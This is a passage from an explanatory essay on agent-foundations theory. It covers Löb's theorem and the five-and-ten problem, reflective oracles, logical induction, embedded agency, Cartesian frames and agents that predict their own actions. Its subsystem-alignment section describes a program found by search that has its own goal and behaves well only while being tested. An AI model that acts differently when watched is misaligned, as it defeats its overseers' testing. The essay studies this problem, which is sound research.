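Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to make an obviously bad choice. In the five-and-ten problem, which Benya Fallenstein wrote about in 2013, an agent can take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars and cares only about money. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent and its universe are two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe pays the agent whatever amount it takes. Before choosing, the agent spends some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

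"If I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

Let P be the sentence "If the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0." An agent that searches long enough for a proof of P always finds one and takes the 5, even though it seems that it should never find such a proof.

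1. Suppose that T proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true too.
4. Therefore, if T proves P, then P is true. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

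Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent mistakenly uses the second half of P as information about what would happen if it took the 10. "If I take 10, I get 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10, which also makes "If I take 10, I get a million" true.

Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that their example favours the 5, because the agent takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 when it doesn't. An agent could instead look for any proof about what the two actions pay, starting with the shortest, and take whichever action looks better. It would take the 10 here, because the true payments are very easy to prove. But if a more complicated program paid the same amounts, the proof of the true payments could become much longer while the misleading proof stayed short, and the agent could then find the misleading one first.

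Using probabilities doesn't automatically help. If an agent is certain it won't take the 10 dollars, its probability of getting 10 dollars given that it takes them is 0/0, which is undefined. A little uncertainty makes the probability defined but not necessarily sensible. Bensinger gives the example of an agent that almost always goes left and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to end badly, so it keeps going left.

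An agent could learn the consequences of its actions by occasionally taking one at random. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent might take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. They also give an example in which such exploration misleads the agent. An applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft, so theft looks profitable when the applicant tries it at random, even though an applicant with a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job.

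### Reflective oracles

Agents that try to predict one another face a related difficulty. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is possible, because the loser would have chosen differently. If each program runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes.

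Game theorists let the players randomize. If both choose heads with probability ½, neither can do better by changing only their own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But a game theorist has to list the players separately from the rest of the world. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted to treat players as ordinary parts of the environment, like "rocks or clouds".

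They used a hypothetical device, the reflective oracle, that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it. In their definition, a machine M is a program that can toss coins and query the oracle O, and that stops with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. A query consists of M and a rational number p from 0 to 1, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. It may answer at random, and its answers to different queries are independent. O is reflective if, for every query (M, p):

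- Pr(M outputs 1) > p implies Pr(O(M, p) = 1) = 1.
- Pr(M outputs 1) < p implies Pr(O(M, p) = 0) = 1.

If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, with any probability.

Let M be a program that queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs the opposite of the result, so M = 1 − O(M, ½). If the oracle returns 1 with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

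- If 1 − q is greater than ½, the definition requires q = 1. But then 1 − q is 0.
- If 1 − q is less than ½, the definition requires q = 0. But then 1 − q is 1.
- The only remaining possibility is 1 − q = ½, so q = ½.

The oracle must therefore answer this query at random, with equal probability for each answer. Other programs lead to different results. The names in the table come from the three versions of Ana, whose choice of tea or coffee illustrated MacKay's argument about forecasts.

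| Program | Its output | Probability that the oracle answers 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary, threshold ½ | the opposite of O(M, ½) | ½ |
| Contrary, threshold 0.7 | the opposite of O(M, 0.7) | 0.3 |
| Suggestible, threshold ½ | the same as O(M, ½) | 0, ½ or 1 |
| Settled, threshold ½ | always 1 | 1 |

For the suggestible program, all three probabilities satisfy the definition, so there is more than one reflective oracle.

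Fallenstein and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle exists by using an infinite-dimensional generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The oracle's required answer jumps from 0 to 1 as the machine's probability passes p, so a continuous function can't represent it. At the jump, they allow every probability from 0 to 1, so the operation F gives a set of permitted values, which is either a single value or an interval. The theorem guarantees a point x that belongs to F(x) if F acts on a compact convex set, its values are non-empty convex sets, and its graph is closed. Here, x lists the probabilities of all the oracle's answers and all the machines' outputs. When x belongs to F(x), the oracle's answers correctly describe machines that use those same answers.

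An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose action 0 pays 20 dollars and action 1 pays 15, and the agent values these outcomes at 1 and 0.75. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E that outputs 1 with probability (value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1)/2, which here is (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The agent queries (E, ½) and performs the action whose number the oracle returns. Since 0.375 is below ½, the oracle returns 0, so the agent takes action 0 and gets 20 dollars. If the environment contains other agents that choose this way using the same oracle, the agents always play a Nash equilibrium.

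This agent avoids the mistake in the five-and-ten problem only because its definition includes a program that computes the effects of each action. The five-and-ten agent had to work out those effects from its own code and its universe's code. Demski and Garrabrant note that whoever supplies such a program has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work".

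### Computing the oracle, and agents that model one another

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a contrary program could calculate the probability that the oracle predicts it will output 1, instead of querying the oracle, and then output 0 if that probability was above ½ and 1 otherwise. Its output would not be random, so the oracle would have to predict it correctly every time, but the oracle would be wrong at least half the time.

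In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved that a program can nevertheless approximate one of the reflective oracles. The program lists all queries and works in stages. At stage k, it chooses answer probabilities for the first k queries from the multiples of 1/2<sup>k</sup>, runs each machine for k steps, and checks that no answer conflicts with the results so far. If it cannot extend its earlier choices without a conflict, it revises them. Because each stage has finitely many choices and a reflective oracle exists, the program eventually stops revising any given answer. Its answers get arbitrarily close to the oracle's, but nobody can tell from the program when they are close enough.

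The paper was mainly about the grain of truth, the condition that an agent's hypotheses include the true world. This condition is hard to satisfy when the world contains other learning agents. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. Each player's best strategy is then of the same kind, so both have a grain of truth. If the players also consider tit for tat, in which a player copies the other's last move, the best strategy may no longer be among those they consider.

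Leike and colleagues solved this problem by having the agent consider every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. The agent's own best strategy is then among those it considers. AIXI lacks this property because no program among its hypotheses can compute AIXI's choices.

Even with a grain of truth, agents may not learn to play well. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who don't know what game they are in. One wants the coins to match and repeats heads, heads, tails. The other wants them to differ and always plays heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always playing heads. The second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither changes, because each started out nearly certain that departing from its routine would bring a reward of 0 forever, and never tests this belief.

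Thompson sampling solves this problem. An agent that uses it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that such agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable environment, even if they don't know the game. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had posed the original problem in 1993 for agents who know the game and simply maximize expected reward. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues judged that the 2016 paper had not correctly formulated or proved a solution to that version, and they supplied one. Leike and Taylor were co-authors on both papers.

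All of these agents have to consult the same oracle. In a game with several equilibria, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, the oracle determines which equilibrium they play. The theory therefore describes agents who already coordinate through a shared oracle and doesn't explain how they came to share it.

### Logical induction

An agent with a reflective oracle needs unlimited computing power. Standard probability theory has a similar requirement, because a perfectly consistent reasoner has to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the reasoner must be as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked what probabilities someone should assign before finishing such a calculation.

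"Logical Induction" (2016) uses an imaginary stock market to assign probabilities to logical sentences. Each day, a deductive process adds to a list of proved theorems, and the market prices every sentence between 0 and 1 dollar. A share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so its price can serve as a probability. Traders buy and sell at the day's prices. The time a trader takes to specify its strategy for day n must grow no faster than some fixed power of n, and the number of shares it buys or sells must vary continuously with the prices.

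On any day, the theorems proved so far rule out some ways of assigning "true" and "false" to all the sentences. Each remaining assignment gives a trader's shares and cash a total value. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and each day's remaining assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader of the permitted kind exploits it.

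Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader who buys one share a day can lose only a limited amount before the proof appears, and then gains 50 cents on each share forever, so this market fails the criterion. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. If someone then proves "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars, whichever is true. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can exploit it by repeating the purchase.

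Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a computable logical inductor, which sets prices by anticipating what traders will do. It can do this even for the sentence "My price today is below 50 cents," which traders should buy if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sell otherwise, because it is then false. A price can be set because traders' strategies must be continuous. For instance, a trader might buy 1 − 2x shares at a price of x, with a negative number meaning a sale. Garrabrant and colleagues add the number of shares bought to the price, keeping the result between 0 and 1, and look for a price that this operation doesn't change. Here the operation turns x into x + (1 − 2x) = 1 − x, so the price is ½, at which the trader neither buys nor sells. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for any continuous strategy and any finite number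 of sentences, and the inductor approximates them by a search.

They proved several results about what a logical inductor believes about itself:

- For a list of sentences that a program can generate quickly, it learns to report its own current probabilities accurately, with errors that shrink to zero.
- If the n-th sentence in a list is "My probability on day n is below p", its probability for that sentence on day n approaches p.
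- Its current probability for a sentence approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to have at a given later date.
- If it supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above p, its probability for the sentence now is at least about p.

The last result is a form of self-trust, which has to be approximate because a logical inductor should not trust its future self about everything. An example is the sentence "Tomorrow my probability for this sentence will be below ½." If the inductor supposes that tomorrow's probability will be exactly ½, it should conclude that the sentence is false. If it supposes only that the probability will be extremely close to ½, it assigns the sentence a probability of about ½. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the theory, describes this as giving the inductor only limited-precision access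 to its future beliefs.

If the axioms behind its theorems are consistent, an inductor also comes to assign, by day n, a probability near 1 that no proof of up to f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from them. Here f can be any computable function, however fast it grows. But the probability it assigns to the axioms being consistent, with no limit on proof length, never approaches 1. This fits with Gödel's result that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency.

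These results allow a system to trust its own reasoning without the inconsistency that Löb's theorem creates for proofs, but they concern beliefs, not actions. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm makes no decisions and uses its resources inefficiently. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, so a robot cannot rely on them when deciding whether to replace its program now.

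### Varela's third value and the probability ½

The contrary program with threshold ½ gives the equation x = 1 − x, where x is the value of "This program outputs 1". The equation has no solution if x must be 0 or 1. Varela's calculus would solve it with the third value, A, and a reflective oracle solves it with the probability ½.

For this program, the two solutions are nearly the same apart from their names. They also match for the suggestible program, whose equation is x = x. Varela's logic allows it to be true, false or A, and the oracle allows 1, 0 or ½. They differ for the contrary program with threshold 0.7, because Varela's logic cannot express the threshold and gives this program the value A as well, whereas the oracle makes it output 1 with probability 0.7. Suppose an agent will receive 10 dollars if a program outputs 1. Unlike the value A, the oracle's probabilities let the agent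 value the payment at 7 dollars for this program and 5 dollars for the one with threshold ½, and compare both with a certain 6 dollars.

Varela's solution is easier to calculate with than a reflective oracle, which no program can compute. His tables, which anyone can fill in by hand, give the value of any compound sentence from the values of its parts, so "A or not A" is A. Calculating with probabilities also requires knowing how the parts are related. If x is a random answer that is true with probability ½, "x or not x" is certainly true, but if y is a second, independent answer with the same probability, "x or not y" is true with probability ¾.

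Besides using fixed points, eigenforms and reflective oracles both describe something that depends on its own effects. A child's perception of a ball guides the movements that produce her next perception, and an oracle's answers affect the programs they describe. Both theories also use self-application. Kauffman's fixed point G(G) applies an operation to itself, and a contrary program queries the oracle about its own code. Both techniques resemble the one behind Kleene's recursion theorem.

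Eigenforms and reflective oracles differ in how one finds the fixed point and what one can do with it. Von Foerster looked for eigenvalues by repeating an operation, but repeating x → 1 − x never leads to ½ unless it starts there. Kauffman's construction always gives a fixed point, but it may not be a number. A reflective oracle's fixed point must, by definition, consist of probabilities. Kakutani's theorem shows that such a fixed point exists, and an agent can use it to choose the action with the highest expected value. Eigenforms had no comparable theorem about choice. In this respect reflective oracles are closer to Nash's equilibria and to the published forecast that Grunberg and Modigliani showed could come true.

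### MacKay's forecast and the five-dollar choice

MacKay argued that Ana, who is deciding what to drink, need not accept a forecast of her choice if accepting it would affect the choice. Self-knowledge also affects the choice in the five-and-ten problem. The sentence P, "taking the 10 pays nothing", resembles the forecast "tea" for the suggestible Ana, who orders whatever she believes she will order. If the agent proves P, it takes the 5 and P is true. If it found no proof of P, it would take the 10 and get 10 dollars, so P would be false. By MacKay's standard, the agent would be right to reject P.

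Ana can disbelieve the scientist who gives her the forecast, but the agent cannot reject P, because it derives P from its own axioms. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists. To avoid believing P, the agent would need different axioms or a search too short to find the proof.

The analogy also fails because P is more than a forecast. An agent that knew it was going to take the 5 but still knew what the 10 would pay could see that it was about to make a mistake. The agent in the problem goes wrong because of what it believes would happen if it took the 10. MacKay asked only whether Ana was bound to accept a forecast of what she would do, so his argument doesn't depend on how she knows what the coffee would be like if she ordered it.

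Demski and Garrabrant come closer to MacKay when they discuss a predictor that tells an agent what it will do. If the agent always does the opposite, as the contrary Ana does, the predictor cannot announce a correct prediction. The predictor can control an agent that goes along with several different predictions by choosing which one to announce. A scientist could get the suggestible Ana to order coffee this way, though MacKay's argument implies that she would not have been mistaken to expect tea. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent determines its own pattern of responses, so it can adopt one that works to its advantage.

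They suggest that an agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. This would make MacKay's conclusion true by design, because any confident forecast that the agent believed about its own choice would be wrong, so the choice would remain open in his sense. The agent would still have to find out what each option is worth, and the security guard example shows that trying options at random can give the wrong answer.

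## 2018 to 2026: embedded agency and world models that contain the agent

Demski and Garrabrant gathered these problems under one name in *Embedded Agency*, which they published as a series of illustrated posts in 2018 and then as a paper. It has two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, and he can hold in his mind every game he might be playing. He can work out what any series of button presses would do in each, so he is uncertain only about which game it is. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

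Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. AIXI is a good mathematical model of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally good one of Emmy. They give four properties of embedded agents like her:

- They have no well-defined channels for input and output.
- They are smaller than their environment.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves.
- They consist of parts similar to the rest of the environment.

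These properties overlap. An agent can improve itself only because it has parts. A large enough environment may contain copies of the agent, and then it is unclear which outputs are the agent's own.

### Emmy's four problems

Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four problems: decision theory, embedded world models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

Decision theory is difficult for Emmy because she takes only one action, and that action is another fact about her world. Alexei has a function from button presses to scores, so he picks the press with the highest score. Emmy has no such function, and the five-and-ten problem shows how she can choose badly as a result.

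An embedded agent may also have to consider situations that haven't occurred. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, whose own payoff rewards honest estimates, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If Alice shows only low cards, she loses nothing when the card is low. But Bob understands how she thinks, so he knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses 1 dollar, which makes her average loss 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob's estimate is always ½ and she always loses 25 cents. Never showing is better on average, even though showing a low card would save her 25 cents. Updateless decision theory recommends this policy, but an agent can choose such a policy in advance only if it can foresee every situation, and an agent smaller than its world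 generally can't.

Robust delegation is the problem of ensuring that a more capable successor pursues Emmy's goals, whether she builds that successor or becomes it by learning. She may be unable to state her goals exactly, and strong optimization exaggerates small errors in the statement, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, tall basketball players are better on average, but a coach who drafts only the tallest candidates should expect them to be less exceptional in ability than in height.

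Subsystem alignment is about conflict inside an agent. Suppose Emmy solves a problem by searching through a huge number of programs for one that works. The program she finds may have a goal of its own, and it may behave well only while she is testing it. Evolution similarly selected for reproduction but produced people who want many other things.

Testing can't rule this out. Suppose Emmy can't understand code and needs a program that only ever prints 1. Among programs of length L that eventually print a 0, the longest wait before the first 0 grows faster than any computable function of L. Any formula Emmy uses to calculate a testing time from L will therefore give too short a time for some programs.

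### Can an agent hold an exact model of its world?

Emmy's world model has to fit inside her. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an exact model can't fit, because it would have to include a model of Emmy as big as Emmy. Counting states is one way to test this claim.

Suppose the robot's memory has 10 bits, so it can be in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 states. Its world has one more bit, a lamp that is on or off, so the world can be in 2,048 states. There aren't enough memory states for each world state to have its own, so some world states must share one.

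Counting these states does not settle the matter, because the memory is part of the world. If the first bit of the memory always copies the lamp, half of the 2,048 states never occur. Each of the other 1,024 has its own memory state, so the robot can always tell what state its whole world is in. The first bit gives the lamp's state, and the memory's contents are the memory's own state. Counting rules out a complete record only if the world outside the memory can be in more than 1,024 states, as it can with eleven lamps. A real room can be in far more states than any real robot's memory.

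Forum readers objected on different grounds. A part can contain a description of the whole, they pointed out, because a short program can describe a large world. For example, a program of a few dozen characters can specify a chessboard pattern on a grid of a trillion squares. The world described can include the agent that stores the program. By Kleene's recursion theorem, the agent can generate the text of a program for the whole world, including the agent, much as a quine prints its own source code.

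The objection and the counting argument are both correct. A 10-bit memory can hold any one of at most 1,024 descriptions, but each may describe a very large world. The robot can have an exact description if its world happens to be one of those described, but most worlds are not. If a room has n bits, fewer than one in 1,024 of its possible states can be described in fewer than n − 10 bits, because fewer than 2<sup>n−10</sup> descriptions are that short.

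Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent might know the true physics of its world and the initial conditions, but it would still have to work out what follows from them. A robot with a perfect description of the room may need to simulate the room to find out where the chair will be at noon. As Popper argued about his predictor, a step-by-step simulation that includes the robot itself can't finish before noon. So an embedded agent may be able to hold an exact description of its world, but it can't in general derive everything it needs to know in time. Uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows is called logical uncertainty.

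### Learning from hypotheses that are all wrong

An agent that can't consider the true world has to learn from hypotheses that are all false, and standard probability theory doesn't guarantee that it will learn well. Suppose a door is open on half of all days, at random, but a robot considers only two hypotheses, that the door is open on 60% of days or on 40%. Each day the door is open multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each day it is closed divides them by 1.5. If the robot starts with even odds, they are about 58 to 1 in favour of 60% when there have been ten more open days than closed ones, and about 58 to 1 in favour of 40% when there have been ten more closed days. Both situations keep recurring, so the robot will forever alternate between being almost certain of one false hypothesis and almost certain of the other.

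Demski and Garrabrant list this oscillation among the possible consequences of leaving the truth out of the hypotheses an agent considers. The agent may also misjudge averages, causes and its own reliability. The oscillation doesn't necessarily make predictions bad, since the robot's probability for an open door stays between 0.4 and 0.6. It causes problems when an agent uses its confidence in a hypothesis for something other than prediction, such as deciding whether to stop collecting data.

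Emmy also needs models at several levels of detail. She can plan a route using a model of tables and chairs, but not one of every atom in them. Demski and Garrabrant find that standard probability theory does not adequately explain when to switch to a more detailed model, or which model to revise when two conflict. One advantage of coarse models is that goals defined in them can survive changes to more detailed models. For example, a person who wants a comfortable chair can keep that goal when physicists change their theory of atoms.

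### Cartesian frames

AIXI is defined with the agent and the environment already separated. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) starts instead with a set W of possible worlds and treats that separation as one of many ways to divide them. A Cartesian frame over W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that gives a world a·e for each option a and environment e. A frame can be written as a table, as in Garrabrant's example of an agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

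| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The first two rows alone describe an agent who has to choose without knowing the weather, while all four rows describe one who sees the weather first. The definition doesn't mention actions or percepts, because Garrabrant wants to derive both from the table.

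This approach describes an agent by what it can control instead of by its actions. The agent controls whether the world is in a set S if one row lies entirely inside S and another lies entirely outside it. Both agents control whether they have an umbrella, but neither controls whether it rains.

A definition of what the agent can observe takes the place of percepts. The agent can observe whether the world is in S if, for any two rows a and b, there is a row c that matches a wherever c's result is in S and matches b everywhere else. The agent can observe rain with all four rows, but not without the last two. For example, if a is "always" and b is "never", then c is "carry it only in rain".

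Garrabrant proves that an agent can't both control and observe the same thing, as long as there is at least one possible environment:

1. Suppose the agent controls and observes S. Then some row a lies entirely inside S, and some row b lies entirely outside S.
2. Since the agent observes S, there is a row c that agrees with b wherever c's result is in S, and with a wherever it is not.
3. Take any column. If c's result there is in S, it equals b's result, which is outside S. If c's result is outside S, it equals a's result, which is inside S. Both cases are impossible.

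Row c would have to behave like the robot that always drives to whichever end of the wall it did not predict. Garrabrant sees a hint of time in the theorem, because what an agent observes must in some sense come before what it controls.

The definitions have some odd consequences. A bystander with only one row controls nothing but counts as observing everything, because it has no two different rows to combine. An agent that can bring about any world counts as observing nothing. In Garrabrant (2020), a talk also titled *Cartesian Frames*, adding a third column for a meteor that strikes before the agent's birth removes even the agent's control of the umbrella, because every row now includes the meteor. Garrabrant accepts these results because "observe" here means only that the agent can make its choice depend on something.

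The agent's boundary can also move. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines operations that transfer part of the agent to the environment, or part of the environment to the agent. Suppose the robot's planner chooses left or right, its motor controller chooses slow or fast, and the path is clear or blocked. These three variables give eight possible worlds, and we can draw the boundary between agent and environment in several ways.

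| Agent | Its options | Possible environments | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and motor controller | 4 | 2: path clear or blocked | direction and speed |
| Planner | 2: left or right | 4: each speed, with the path clear or blocked | direction |
| Motor controller | 2: slow or fast | 4: each direction, with the path clear or blocked | speed |

The planner is a subagent of the robot in the same sense that a sales department is a subagent of a company. Commitment creates another kind of subagent. For example, a driver who rules out one of three roads removes that road's row from her table and leaves the columns unchanged.

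They can also change how much detail the worlds contain. In one example, an agent gets an apple, an orange or chocolate, and values either fruit at 2 and chocolate at 3. If the worlds record only these values, the columns for apples and oranges become identical and can be merged.

A Cartesian frame can thus show exactly what changes when somebody redraws the boundary, but it does not explain how Emmy chooses. Garrabrant assumes that the agent is free to pick any row and leaves aside which one it actually picks. The theory also assumes that the table is already complete, whereas the agent in the five-and-ten problem went wrong because it had no reliable way to fill in the row for the action it wasn't going to take.

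### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Naturalized induction requires an agent to find itself in its model of the world. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proposes a formal decision theory for this. The agent's hypotheses cover both the physical state of the world and the results of computations, and different hypotheses may describe the physical state in different terms. An operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the physical world is running, and the agent can use it to locate its own program.

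Suppose a pocket calculator displays the millionth digit of π. To decide whether the calculator computed this digit, we can ask whether the display would have been different if the digit had been different. It would, but the temperature of a stone on the same table would not. The question makes sense only if we leave the value of the digit open, even though mathematics determines it.

Infra-Bayesian reasoning can leave this open. The agent considers a set of probability distributions without assigning probabilities to them, and judges each policy by its worst case. With a single ordinary distribution, the bridge transform breaks down and nearly every program counts as running everywhere.

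The theory replaces Bensinger's bridge hypotheses with a general rule for finding computations in physical states. But it doesn't allow the agent to prefer that a computation not run, and people do seem to have such preferences. For instance, someone may want a detailed simulation of a person in pain to stop.

### Agents that predict their own actions

A more direct way to put AIXI into its world is to have it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such a variant, joint AIXI, whose programs output the entire history of actions and percepts instead of taking the actions as input.

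Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a simple environment that returns each action as the next percept. If the agent's actions are 0, 1, 1, 0, the history is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. AIXI learns this easily, because one short program returns the last action whatever it was. Joint AIXI's programs must also print the actions, and they gain or lose weight depending on how well they predict them. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint model never settles on the prediction that the percept will copy the action. The probability it assigns to the whole series of correct percepts falls to zero.

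Normalization is a partial remedy. As with AIXI, the probabilities that the model gives to the possible percepts may sum to less than 1. If the model gives the correct percept a probability of 0.5 and the wrong one 0.01, normalization divides each by their sum, 0.51, which raises the probability of the correct percept to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized model eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are.

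Together, the two results show that the original model's error in the copying environment lies in the probability it gives to histories that end. In the long run, it gives the wrong percept very little probability compared with the correct one, so the missing probability must belong to those histories. If missing probability is the chance of death, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter proposed, the joint model correctly predicts what the agent will perceive if it survives, but keeps predicting that the agent will die.

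The failure may never occur in practice, because Wyeth and Hutter's proof lets an adversary choose the actions, while joint AIXI chooses its own and may never produce the harmful sequence. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments, and whether normalization also helps when the environment is random.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), also co-authored by Hutter, develops self-prediction into a theory of agents that learn about one another. Each agent considers hypotheses about "universes", each describing the agent, its environment and how both change as the agent learns. It uses the same hypotheses to predict its next action and percept.

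Meulemans and colleagues' main assumption is a grain of truth, meaning that the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses. Under this assumption, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even while other agents learn and change their behaviour. The researchers use reflective oracles to construct agents that satisfy the assumption and also consider every computable universe. These agents can therefore predict one another consistently, but only with an oracle that no program can compute.

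The agent's beliefs about itself then affect its beliefs about others. Like Solomonoff's predictor, the agent gives simpler universes more weight, and a universe with two similar agents is simpler than one with two unrelated agents. Suppose an agent's program has 100 bits. If two agents' programs were independent, they would match with a probability of about 2<sup>−100</sup>. But a description of the universe can include the program once, with an instruction of perhaps 5 bits to use it again. Universes with an exact copy then have about 2<sup>−5</sup>, or 1 in 32, of the weight, however long the program is. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity prior always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment. They add that such similarity is common in practice, since several AI systems may come from the same base model.

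This matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against a copy of itself. Each can cooperate or defect, and the agent's payoffs might be as follows.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the copy does, the agent gets more by defecting. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, therefore recommends defection, as does classical game theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the action given which the agent expects the best outcome. If the agent believes its copy will make the same choice with probability p, cooperating yields 3p on average, and defecting yields p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better if p is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. An agent that knows it is playing an exact copy has p = 1, so it cooperates and gets 3, while two agents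 who reason causally each get 1.

A defender of causal decision theory can reply that the agent can't affect the copy's choice, so it gives up a payoff by cooperating. But if both run the same deterministic program on the same input, the agent can't defect while the copy cooperates, so the payoff of 5 is not available. This supports the evidential calculation but doesn't fully secure it, because a deterministic agent that is sure it will cooperate still has to decide what would happen if it defected, which is the difficulty in the five-and-ten problem.

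Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent never tries. For example, two similar agents might both keep defecting because neither has tried cooperating to see whether the other would too.

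### Would this help with real AI systems?

Nobody builds AI systems that search for proofs about their own source code or consult reflective oracles, so a sceptic can doubt that theories of such agents will make real systems safer. Demski and Garrabrant reply that they don't expect a future system to fail because it is "bad at counterfactuals", and that they mostly aren't trying to connect each puzzle to a particular failure. They compare their work to science and more applied alignment research to engineering. They worry that developers will build powerful systems while using mistaken basic concepts of what an agent is, and will have to rely on trial and error.

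They also answer the complaint that nobody could run AIXI. A model that is too slow to run can still help a theorist understand something that also occurs in faster models. Their own objection is that AIXI differs in kind from an embedded agent, which has problems that AIXI doesn't have even approximately.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the programme hard to evaluate because it doesn't identify a failure that better concepts would have prevented. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that evolution produced human brains without understanding embedded agency. A capable agent can therefore be built without that understanding, so their case depends on the claim that it is necessary for being confident in the agent. Meulemans and colleagues connect their work to practice more directly. They point out that AI agents based on large pretrained models, like their theoretical agents, already use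 a single model to predict both their own actions and their observations. Experimenters can test whether such systems also come to cooperate with their copies.

### Who draws the boundary?

Ashby's observer decides which variables make up a system, and anyone who uses a Cartesian frame similarly decides which part of the world is the agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends this to whether something is an agent at all. Abel and colleagues take four properties that many definitions of agency require, and argue that deciding whether a system has any of them requires first making a choice.

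| Property | What someone has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is separate from its surroundings | where its boundary is | A stick may or may not be part of the person who uses it |
| It is the source of its actions | which variables count as possible causes | A wall falls when a wrecking ball hits it |
| It has a goal | what makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20° could have the goal of setting 20° |
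| It adapts | which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule can give different outputs for different inputs |

They call these four choices together a reference frame. A thermostat can be an agent in one frame and not in another.

Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but their examples do not show this, because a choice can be necessary without every option being equally good. They themselves suggest, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we might prefer the frame that best predicts or explains a system's behaviour, but they leave the selection of frames to later research.

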